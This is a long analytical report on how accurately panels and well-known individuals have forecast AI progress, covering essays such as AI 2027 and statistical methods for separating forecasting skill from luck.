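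Early results like these may exaggerate how much a panel underestimates the pace of AI progress. If an event forecast for 2030 happens in 2026, the forecast immediately counts as an underestimate, but an overestimate can't be scored until the deadline. For example, the experts' forecast that driverless cars will provide 20% of ride-hailing trips in 2030 will have been far too high if the share that year is 5%. The climate forecasts in the 2022 tournament looked respectable until 2024.

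### Superforecasters changed their minds more

In the spring of 2026 the panelists again answered a question from their first survey, about how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised, on which credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed.

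By then, superforecasters had come to expect AI advances almost as soon as the experts did, and on some questions sooner. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century, was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050, and they expected the eight-hour time horizon two years earlier than the experts did. A planner who dismisses superforecasters because of their 9.7% average in 2022 is judging them by views that many no longer hold.

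Frequent updating helped superforecasters in their original tournament, but it helps much less with a roadmap that a government writes once and follows for years. A planner who relied on the superforecasters of 2022 would have had to consult them again every few months to benefit from their skill. Their upward revision also suggests that they had given too little weight to evidence others had already noticed, such as the rapid rise in test scores.

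### What the results say about working near the frontier

People who work on AI were somewhat better at predicting its abilities. AI specialists did better than superforecasters in 2022, and the young AI professionals in the AI Digest survey came closer on FrontierMath than a more eminent panel did. Their advantage is less clear on non-technical questions, and the same young professionals misjudged both revenue and public concern.

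None of these projects tested insiders as a group. The 2022 tournament compared superforecasters with specialists, whoever employed them, and AI Digest accepted anyone who wanted to answer. The panel has an industry category, but only 20 of the 76 people in it work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is best known for chips. Another 21 work for other large AI developers or heavily funded AI companies, or have contributed to leading models. The rest came from other sources, including lists of academic authors and recommendations by other panelists.

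A minority this small could have quite different expectations without changing the category's median. Suppose the 20 employees of frontier companies all forecast a score of 80% and the other 56 people in the category all forecast 50%. The median would be 50%, the same as for a group of economists who all said 50%. The finding that industry professionals and economists agree therefore doesn't rule out a large difference between frontier companies and everybody else.

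Frontier staff were also less likely to take part. About 18% of the experts whom Murphy and colleagues first set out to recruit worked for a leading AI developer, but only 8% of those who responded did. The main results hardly changed when the researchers weighted the responses to raise that share to 16% and adjust for age, experience and several other characteristics. This is some evidence against a very large difference between the frontier staff who answered and the other experts. Those who didn't answer may have been busier, bound by stricter confidentiality rules, or less interested in what outsiders think.

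Insiders probably forecast near-term test scores better than outsiders do. The best FrontierMath score rose by about two and a half percentage points a month between April and December 2025. An employee who saw a new model's result two months before its release would have started about five points ahead of the public, or half of the panel's error for that year. That lead would matter very little for a forecast about 2030.

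The panel could score its 20 frontier employees separately as questions resolve, to test whether people inside the companies are better at predicting only AI itself or also what the rest of the world does with it. Twenty people is a small group, but each can answer more than 60 questions a year, and many of those questions concern electricity use, hiring and drug sales as well as test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it is keen to identify its most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other topics.

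## How well-known individual forecasters of AI have done

Members of a forecasting panel are easy to compare because they all answer the same questions. Planners more often hear from well-known individuals, who forecast in essays, scenarios and interviews. Somebody has to decide afterwards which sentences were predictions and how accurate each one was, and that person is often the forecaster or an admirer. People have now graded forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, and those in *AI 2027*, sometimes with opposite results.

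### A 2021 essay about 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026. At each stage he wrote what seemed the most plausible next step, though he didn't expect every detail to come true. In 2025 a reader picked out 35 of its predictions about 2022 to 2024 and graded them.

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
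|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Number of predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Just over half of the predictions were right and a fifth were wrong. The share that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The last column adds up the yearly figures. The grader's totals of 19, 8 and 6 add up to 33, but the grader gave the overall number as 35. With two points for a right answer and one for a partly right answer, the yearly figures give an average of 1.34, while the grader reported 1.43. These discrepancies are too small to change the result.

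The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search. The grader changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, who did not check them all. Some predictions, such as that hype about AI would build in 2022, were much easier than others, such as the computing power of the largest training run in 2024. The grader therefore rated difficulty too, and found that every clearly wrong prediction had been at least somewhat speculative.

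Kokotajlo discussed the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of AI agents that check one another's work. He said he had simply asked what the obvious next step was for existing technology, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. But he put the fight between the United States and China over chips in 2024, two years too late.

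Kokotajlo's worst misses concerned politics and industry. He overestimated what governments and political movements would do with AI, expecting AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024, but it got worse. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo disagreed, because he had also predicted that by 2026 there would be no self-driving cars and AI would not raise economic growth. He underestimated how many people would use AI, expecting hundreds of millions to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

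Readers have scored some of the same predictions in opposite ways. The essay said that in 2024 nobody would train a model substantially bigger than the previous year's. The grader listed this among the essay's most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. The grader called the claim that hype would begin to fade in 2024 a clear miss, but another reader replied that it was completely right. Kokotajlo accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but thinks the effect may be as large as he predicted and nobody has noticed. If so, nobody can score the prediction, and planners can't use it as an early sign.

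### Measuring how fast a scenario is coming true

In the scenario *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues applied the same method with many more numbers. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while their median dates were somewhat later. These are consistent, because a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think that AGI is more likely to come after 2029 than before it.

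If events follow a scenario in roughly the right order, a grader can compare their pace with the scenario's. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this with a multiplier, where 1 means progress is on pace and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so on this measure progress was roughly 2/6, or a third, of the predicted pace.

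The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of software repair would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the overall pace at about 65%. It averaged the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Treating all 15 predictions equally would have given a higher figure, a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned compute, which had grown mostly on schedule.

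Suppose, for example, that seven compute predictions are exactly on pace and four other categories have two predictions each, all at half pace. Averaging by category gives (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.6, while averaging by prediction gives (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15 = 0.73. The AI Futures Project argued that compute is less informative than the other categories, since most of the uncertainty is about how capable AI will be with a given amount of compute. That is a good reason to average by category, and the team wasn't favoring itself, since this choice made its scenario look worse.

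Applying the multiplier to the scenario's dates also gives a new forecast. The scenario's rapid takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, began at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and lasted until the end of that year. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the takeoff would start at the end of 2027 and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the team estimated that it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

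However, an error in the starting point can distort the multiplier. The scenario's weakest result was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, which reached only 17% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025, made before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, had been too high. Uplift only reached that estimated level at the end of 2025. The team had also published the wrong line in a graph. METR's time horizons advanced at 0.66 times the pace of that line, but at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast the team had intended to publish.

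Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August, events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Part of the rise from 65% may have come from the team dropping its older predictions, including the badly missed one about software repair. The largest remaining error concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the team used. China's government had also not merged the country's AI projects, although it does in the scenario.

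The assessment changed again in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, then AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. The new assessment is based on one company and one uncertain estimate. At the low end of METR's range, the overall speedup would be 1.3, and the five-month lead could disappear.

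The team has changed its dates as much as its grades. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for one from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027. Lifland's August median was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive by October 2070. By November they and their co-authors all expected an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. A planner who uses these forecasts needs to check when they were made, and should note how widely close colleagues can disagree when they have the same evidence.

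### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted AGI by 2027, enormous spending on computing, and an arms race between the United States and China. Two scorecards of his predictions came out in 2026, one in March and one two years after the essay appeared. AI did much of the work on both. Claude wrote most of the March analysis from web searches, and Gemini checked it for flaws. Claude also helped research and draft the later scorecard.

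The later scorecard rated three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The successes concerned technology and money. Aschenbrenner had expected compute and better algorithms each to make training about 3.2 times more effective every year (half an order of magnitude), or roughly ten times together. An earlier audit had found that this roughly matched the evidence, and investment had grown even faster than he predicted.

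Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was harder to grade. He had expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. The March scorecard called this his clearest miss, because the most generous estimate was $60 billion. A reader objected that this was within a factor of two and that the deadline was still months away, and the scorecard's author agreed that the mark was a bit harsh. Reports that spring put OpenAI at $25 billion or more and Anthropic at $19 billion to $20 billion, or about $45 billion together. If that total kept growing 4.8-fold a year, as the leading companies' revenue did in 2025, it would pass $100 billion about six months later, in the autumn. Later in 2026, the leading companies' revenue overtook the figures in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner's forecast may therefore prove only a few months early, though that also depends on which companies a grader counts.

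The later scorecard marked only one prediction wrong, that open-source AI would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the leading closed ones, and much cheaper. The very best models are still closed, so the prediction is correct if read narrowly. The grader chose the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policy advice relies on it. He wanted companies to guard their models like state secrets, which does little good if anyone can download a nearly equal model for free months later. The grader said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the question.

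The grades cover his account of geopolitics less fully. The March scorecard gave little space to the arms race until a reader pointed out that it was central to the essay. Readers then disagreed about the evidence. Chinese companies had become more competitive, but there was little sign of the Chinese government racing to build AGI. The US government had also not started the national AGI project that Aschenbrenner expected by 2027 or 2028. Test scores and spending are easier to check than a rivalry between states, so a forecaster can score well on a scorecard that leaves out much of what a foreign ministry would want to know.

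### Amodei on code and "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. People often quote the second statement as if it were a firm prediction.

About seven months later Amodei told an interviewer that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held on many teams, not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by a researcher at Redwood Research, checked this against public statements and conversations with Anthropic staff. The researcher concluded that AI wrote about 90% of the code on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. These figures count only code that engineers had merged into a shared codebase. Including throwaway scripts would bring the company-wide share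 closer to 90%. Many people took Amodei to mean all professional programming, and by that standard the forecast did much worse.

The researcher read Amodei's wording as giving a roughly 65% chance that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. On that reading, his Brier score is 0.42. Someone who gave it a 30% chance would have scored 0.09. The researcher expected the share to reach 90% after nine to fifteen months, which would mean the forecast was off by months rather than years. In June 2026, fifteen months after the prediction, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. "Most" could mean 60% or 95%, so this doesn't show when the share passed 90%.

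The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much faster people work, because AI makes it easy to produce extra tests and charts that nobody would otherwise have made. The researcher guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

Amodei's larger forecast is about what he calls "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. A company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that the wording varied. Anthropic's formal submission to the White House said only that powerful AI "could" emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and Amodei's original essay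 said it might take much longer. If no such system exists by mid-2027, only the first of these three statements will be wrong.

Redwood Research proposed counting Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. It gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. It also worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027 to what should happen in 2026 if Anthropic was right.

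| Month in 2026 | Speed of research engineers with AI | Engineering task that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.8 times normal | One day of work |
| June | Almost 3 times normal | Two weeks of work |
| September | About 5 times normal | Many months of work |

The results of autumn 2026 fit different rows of this table. Redwood Research halves METR's time horizons to allow for the messier work inside a company, so the 27 hours that public models had reached by November become 13.5 hours, or less than two working days. That is slightly past the March milestone and far short of the June one, although unreleased models may do better.

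Measuring the pace of research gives a different result. Redwood Research had guessed that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues derived the same speedup from METR's estimate, so by Redwood's conversion Anthropic had already passed the milestone for September. The conversion is rough, and AI may also be helping with work besides engineering. METR and Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain about what the evidence means, so neither row is conclusive.

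Amodei's forecast is still open in early December 2026, but the early end of its range has nearly passed. AI meets part of his definition of powerful AI, most clearly in mathematics, where it now proves theorems that nobody had proved before. It does not yet replace AI researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is a doubled pace of progress, which is much less than full automation, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if existing trends lasted "only a year or two longer", which points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, later than his original forecast.

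Redwood Research will probably be right about the date, but it underestimated some of the progress in 2026. It had expected engineers to be about 1.75 times faster by December, and AI to manage tasks about four times as long as METR's when the results were easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the and second figure seems to be about 20 times. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all office work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If that happens, a planner who had treated Amodei's date as a year too early would have done better than one who dismissed it.

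### How late, and who is grading

These forecasters were mostly right about the direction of the technology and less reliable about dates. If Redwood Research's estimate is right, the 90% level Amodei predicted took two to three times as long to reach as the four and a half months in the middle of his range. At 65% of the predicted pace, the events in *AI 2027* would take about one and a half times as long as predicted, and at 90% about 1.1 times. A planner who hears that a capability is three years away could use the same ratios to test a roadmap. At 65% of the pace, the capability would arrive in a little over four and a half years. But the fight over chips and the acceleration at Anthropic both came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, so the range also has to include earlier dates.

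Moving the dates later doesn't help with the political predictions. Kokotajlo's divided internet and the Chinese project in *AI 2027* depended on particular choices by governments or political movements, and there was no trend line for those choices. A planner who accepts such a forecaster's view of what AI will be able to do should get a separate opinion on how people will respond.

Who grades a forecast matters less than whether anybody fixed the rules beforehand. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, praised the 2021 essay as easy to mistake for a slightly garbled history of the following years. That is a fair impression of the whole, but it doesn't count the misses. In the autumn of 2025 a reader's review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, called the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and put the world about a month behind. The forecasters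 themselves later put progress at 65% of the predicted pace, which would have left the world about two months behind after six months. They were stricter than their reader because they had published numbers and had to compare them with the results. Amodei had no such numbers for Anthropic's code when he declared his prediction true.

Some forecasts are too vague to grade. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, reported in September that both men thought something terrifying could happen within months. A planner can take this as a reason to pay attention, but cannot assign it a probability or say later whether it came true.

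### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra offers a better example. In January 2026 she named two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she put at about 20%. She graded her forecasts in August with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | By August | Task with a 20% chance | By August |
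|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
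| Game design | Make a two-hour story game as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a leading journal | Done "in spirit" |

Anyone can check this record for calibration. If her probabilities are right, about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones should be achieved by the end of December, which would give her a Brier score of 0.16. Ten predictions are too few to prove much, but her score will still be worse if her probabilities are too bold or too timid. Amodei's "may" and Kokotajlo's story can't be scored this way.

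Cotra's careful wording didn't prevent every dispute about whether a prediction had been beaten. By August AI had solved more than a dozen open mathematical questions, with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Several people told Cotra that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. She called the prediction beaten in spirit, because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she wrote it, but said that the strict answer was ambiguous. She also decided that she had set the two film tasks too close together.

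Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was well ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on track. Her forecast of METR's time horizon for the year already looked clearly too low by early March.

Her older work contains a more serious error. In 2020 she built a well-known model of when AI might transform the economy. Its estimates of spending and the price of computing held up well, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the true figure was closer to 200%. Over five years, algorithms become about four times as efficient at the first rate and about 240 times as efficient at the second. She had said at the time that she was least sure of this input, so readers knew to check it when new evidence came in.

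## How to tell skill from luck in a forecasting record

A planner can check most of Cotra's scorecard without knowing how an AI model works. In January 2026 it took some expertise to judge whether AI would soon play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old, but by August anyone could look up the answer. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, based his case for track records on this kind of change. He asked how a novice, who can't judge a subject directly, can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

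1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. other people's assessments of the experts, including formal credentials
4. signs that an expert has a stake in the answer or is biased
5. the experts' track records

Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five sources of evidence. A novice often can't tell whether a technical argument is sound, and a polished speaker can seem better informed than they are. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a sceptical reply to his project, agrees that novices have little hope of settling such questions. Conflicts of interest are easier to find. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But an expert without a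 conflict of interest can still be wrong.

Agreement between experts helps only if each might have noticed the other's mistake. If a second expert accepts 80% of a colleague's true claims and 80% of the false ones, the second opinion adds nothing. If the second expert accepts 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, agreement triples the odds that a claim is true.

Track records avoid these problems because a statement that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to check later. Goldman's example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, which anyone there will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something that others don't. Goldman added that a lucky guess is unlikely on many expert questions because they have so many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. Many forecasting questions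 about AI have only two possible answers, so lucky guesses are much more likely.

### How many predictions are enough

Suppose a forecaster gets 60% of yes/no questions right when guessing would get 50%. The standard error, which measures how much a hit rate typically varies by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n) for n independent questions. With 24 questions, it is 10 percentage points, so 60% is only one standard error above guessing. With about 96 questions, it falls to 5 points, which puts 60% two standard errors above guessing, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The reader who graded Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had only 35 predictions to assess.

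Picking the best performer from a crowd makes luck harder to rule out. If 400 people guess at random on ten yes/no questions, each has an 11 in 1,024 chance of getting at least nine right, so about four will. There is roughly a one-in-three chance that somebody gets all ten. AI Digest's 2025 survey was about this size, with 421 respondents and ten resolved questions. Its respondents were not guessing at random, but a high rank in one such survey is still weak evidence of skill. A second round helps a great deal, because if the four lucky guessers answer ten new questions, there is only about a 4% chance that any of them gets nine or more right again.

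Probabilities carry more information than hits and misses, but comparing forecasters still takes many questions. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers events with a true 50% chance of happening. Someone who knows this scores 0.25 on the Brier scale every time. Someone who always says 60% scores either 0.16 or 0.36, for a slightly worse average of 0.26. On a single question, luck moves the less accurate forecaster's score by 0.1 in either direction, which is ten times the difference in skill. After 100 questions, the less accurate forecaster still has about a 16% chance of being ahead, and after 400, about a 2% chance.

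MacKay also gives a rule for comparing two real forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by about ten percentage points. A gap of more than 0.02 between their average scores over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck. He won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

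### Predictions with a common cause

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which AI questions often aren't. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five AI tests in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect how capable a model is in general. If the results of n predictions correlate with one another at r, they are worth about as much as this many independent predictions:

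Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.3, 15 AI predictions count as 15/5.2, or about three. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Even 1,000 would count as only 3.3. A planner who wants more evidence needs predictions whose outcomes have different causes, such as predictions about court rulings or hiring, or predictions from a period when AI was developing differently.

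Correlated questions also let reckless forecasters win contests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting political and economic events for 2025 in September 2024, when many of the answers depend on who wins the American presidential election. An honest forecaster allows for both results, so most of their probabilities are moderate. A gambler who answers every question as if one candidate will win has about a 50% chance of an outstanding score and a 50% chance of a terrible one. With hundreds of entrants, the winner will probably be someone who gambled correctly. The paper quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to structuring their answers to improve their chance of winning, even though it made them less accurate.

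A single factor, the pace of AI progress, largely decided all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new starting date each time, so that one event can't decide the whole record.

Forecasts also become correlated when people copy the leaders. In *Track Records*, Huang modelled simulated scientists who tossed a coin repeatedly to estimate its bias and could all see how accurate everyone's past predictions were. When they adjusted their estimates towards those of the colleagues with the best records, the group became less accurate overall and worse at recognising its real experts, because it settled too early on the opinions of a few. A planner should therefore prefer forecasts that people made before they saw anyone else's.

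### Easy questions and hard ones

A raw score depends heavily on the questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven AI models as forecasters. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores, and differences between models for only 0.5%. The 0.5% figure is uncertain with so few models, and people may differ more than these models did. Still, if two forecasters answered different questions, the difference between their scores may be due more to the questions than to the forecasters.

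Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their Brier scores by picking easy ones, as *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) points out. Huang mentions the opposite case, a top scientist who cares only about extremely difficult problems and so has a worse record than less able colleagues.

A skill score adjusts for difficulty by comparing a forecaster with a simple rule, called the baseline, on the same questions:

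Skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, someone no better than the baseline gets 0, and anyone worse gets a negative score. Suppose eight of 100 unusual events happen. Someone who predicts "no change" every time, giving each event a 0% chance, has a Brier score of 0.08. A forecaster who scores 0.10 looks excellent compared with the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but their skill score against the "no change" baseline is 1 − 0.10/0.08 = −0.25, so a planner would have done better to assume that nothing would happen.

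Skill scores can also reveal ability that a calibration check misses. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals meet to elect a pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is more useful, but it looks less well calibrated because one in five of the front-runners won instead of one in ten. Its Brier score is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for equal odds, which gives it a skill score of about 0.14 relative to equal odds.

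MacKay warns that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions. Some sets of questions leave more room for skill than others, and a baseline doesn't fully correct for this. Comparing people who answered the same questions is safer. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scores each forecaster on a question relative to everyone else who answered it, then averages the results over a season. However, someone can beat a crowd that is badly wrong and still be a poor guide. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists did better than the superforecasters on the Olympiad question but much worse than someone who answered 50%.

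The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has an unusually open record, but its hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the predicted events seemed at the time. The report grades 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. It argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions concern unusual events. If well-informed people at the time would have given these events a 20% chance on average, they would have expected about 14 hits, and 33 would be remarkable. At 60%, they would have expected about 41, and 33 would be disappointing.

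The partial hits matter too, because the writers grade their own predictions. Only two of their ten predictions from 2025 were full hits, but five partial hits raise the score from 20% to 45%. To their credit, they publish a reason for every grade.

Some of their misses would still have been useful to a planner. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A company that needed three years to find new suppliers would have benefited from the warning.

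### When a famous hit is a bad sign

People often become known as good forecasters by predicting one dramatic event that hardly anyone else expected. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, who study business decisions, argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

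In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) described the results for forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes (six) had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other forecasters. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final period by predicting high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

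Extreme events are rare, so people who use all the available evidence seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary of the research, says that people who overreact to small signs predict them much more often. Suppose there is one crash in 20 years. A careful forecaster predicts a crash only once, when the evidence is unusually strong, and has a 20% chance of picking the right year. A reckless one predicts a crash in ten of the 20 years and has a 50% chance of including the right one. If the two types are equally common, about five in seven of the people who correctly predicted the crash are reckless. Each of these reckless forecasters also gave nine false alarms, which few people remember.

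*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same effect in a simulation. It compares the best possible forecast with an "extremist" forecast that was always far too high. Over all outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the best forecast. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist looked better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. Journalists looking for people who foresaw a financial crisis make the same mistake, because they examine only the forecasts for the year it happened.

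A post on the finance blog Daily Speculations objects that the *Wall Street Journal* data covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. It also argues that the main result, a correlation of 0.53 between correct extreme forecasts and average error, follows partly from how Denrell and Fang defined "extreme". They counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and people who often stray that far will naturally make larger errors. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but it partly restates Denrell and Fang's own explanation that people who stray far from the average will sometimes predict extreme outcomes correctly.

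### Why bold AI forecasts have done better

In AI, the forecasts that looked extreme have often been the accurate ones. The expert panel's forecast for a hard programming test was far too cautious. Even Cotra set her January forecast of AI's time horizon too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026). A planner who had dismissed everyone whose bold forecast came true would have ignored some of the best forecasters of AI's abilities.

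Lerch and colleagues' simulation helps to explain the difference. The extremist looked best on extreme outcomes only when those outcomes were hard to predict. When the evidence was strong, the best forecast did best on those outcomes too. Inflation moves up and down for many reasons, while scores on AI tests have mostly risen along trends that were easy to plot. A forecast that only extended the trend could therefore seem extreme to experts who expected a slowdown.

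Boldness alone didn't make people accurate, though. Events have moved at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, according to the AI Futures Project's first estimate. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than the other respondents but were no more accurate overall. A few respondents forecast scores above 1.82 on RE-Bench, the machine-learning research test, though Epoch AI estimates that 1.82 is the highest score possible.

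Denrell and Fang's warning therefore needs adapting for AI. A planner can compare a bold forecast with the existing trend as well as with expert opinion. If the forecast only extended the trend, its success shows that the forecaster took the data seriously when others didn't, which is useful but doesn't take rare talent. The planner should also look for cases where the forecaster correctly expected less than others did. Someone who always predicts faster progress will have a good record as long as AI keeps exceeding expectations, but that record doesn't show whether they would notice a slowdown. The three AI Futures Project employees in the 2025 survey pass this test on one question, where they correctly expected less public concern about AI than most respondents did.

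The original warning applies fully to events that have no trend line, such as a crash in AI companies' share prices. If one commentator among hundreds names the right month, a planner should find out how many other crashes that person has predicted.

### Overconfidence that shows before the answers do

Some weaknesses in a group's forecasts are visible before any question resolves. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Many of the questions asked for a range that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer. For a question about how AI would rank against human contestants in a programming competition, Carlini (2025) found that no possible answer fell within more than half of the ranges.

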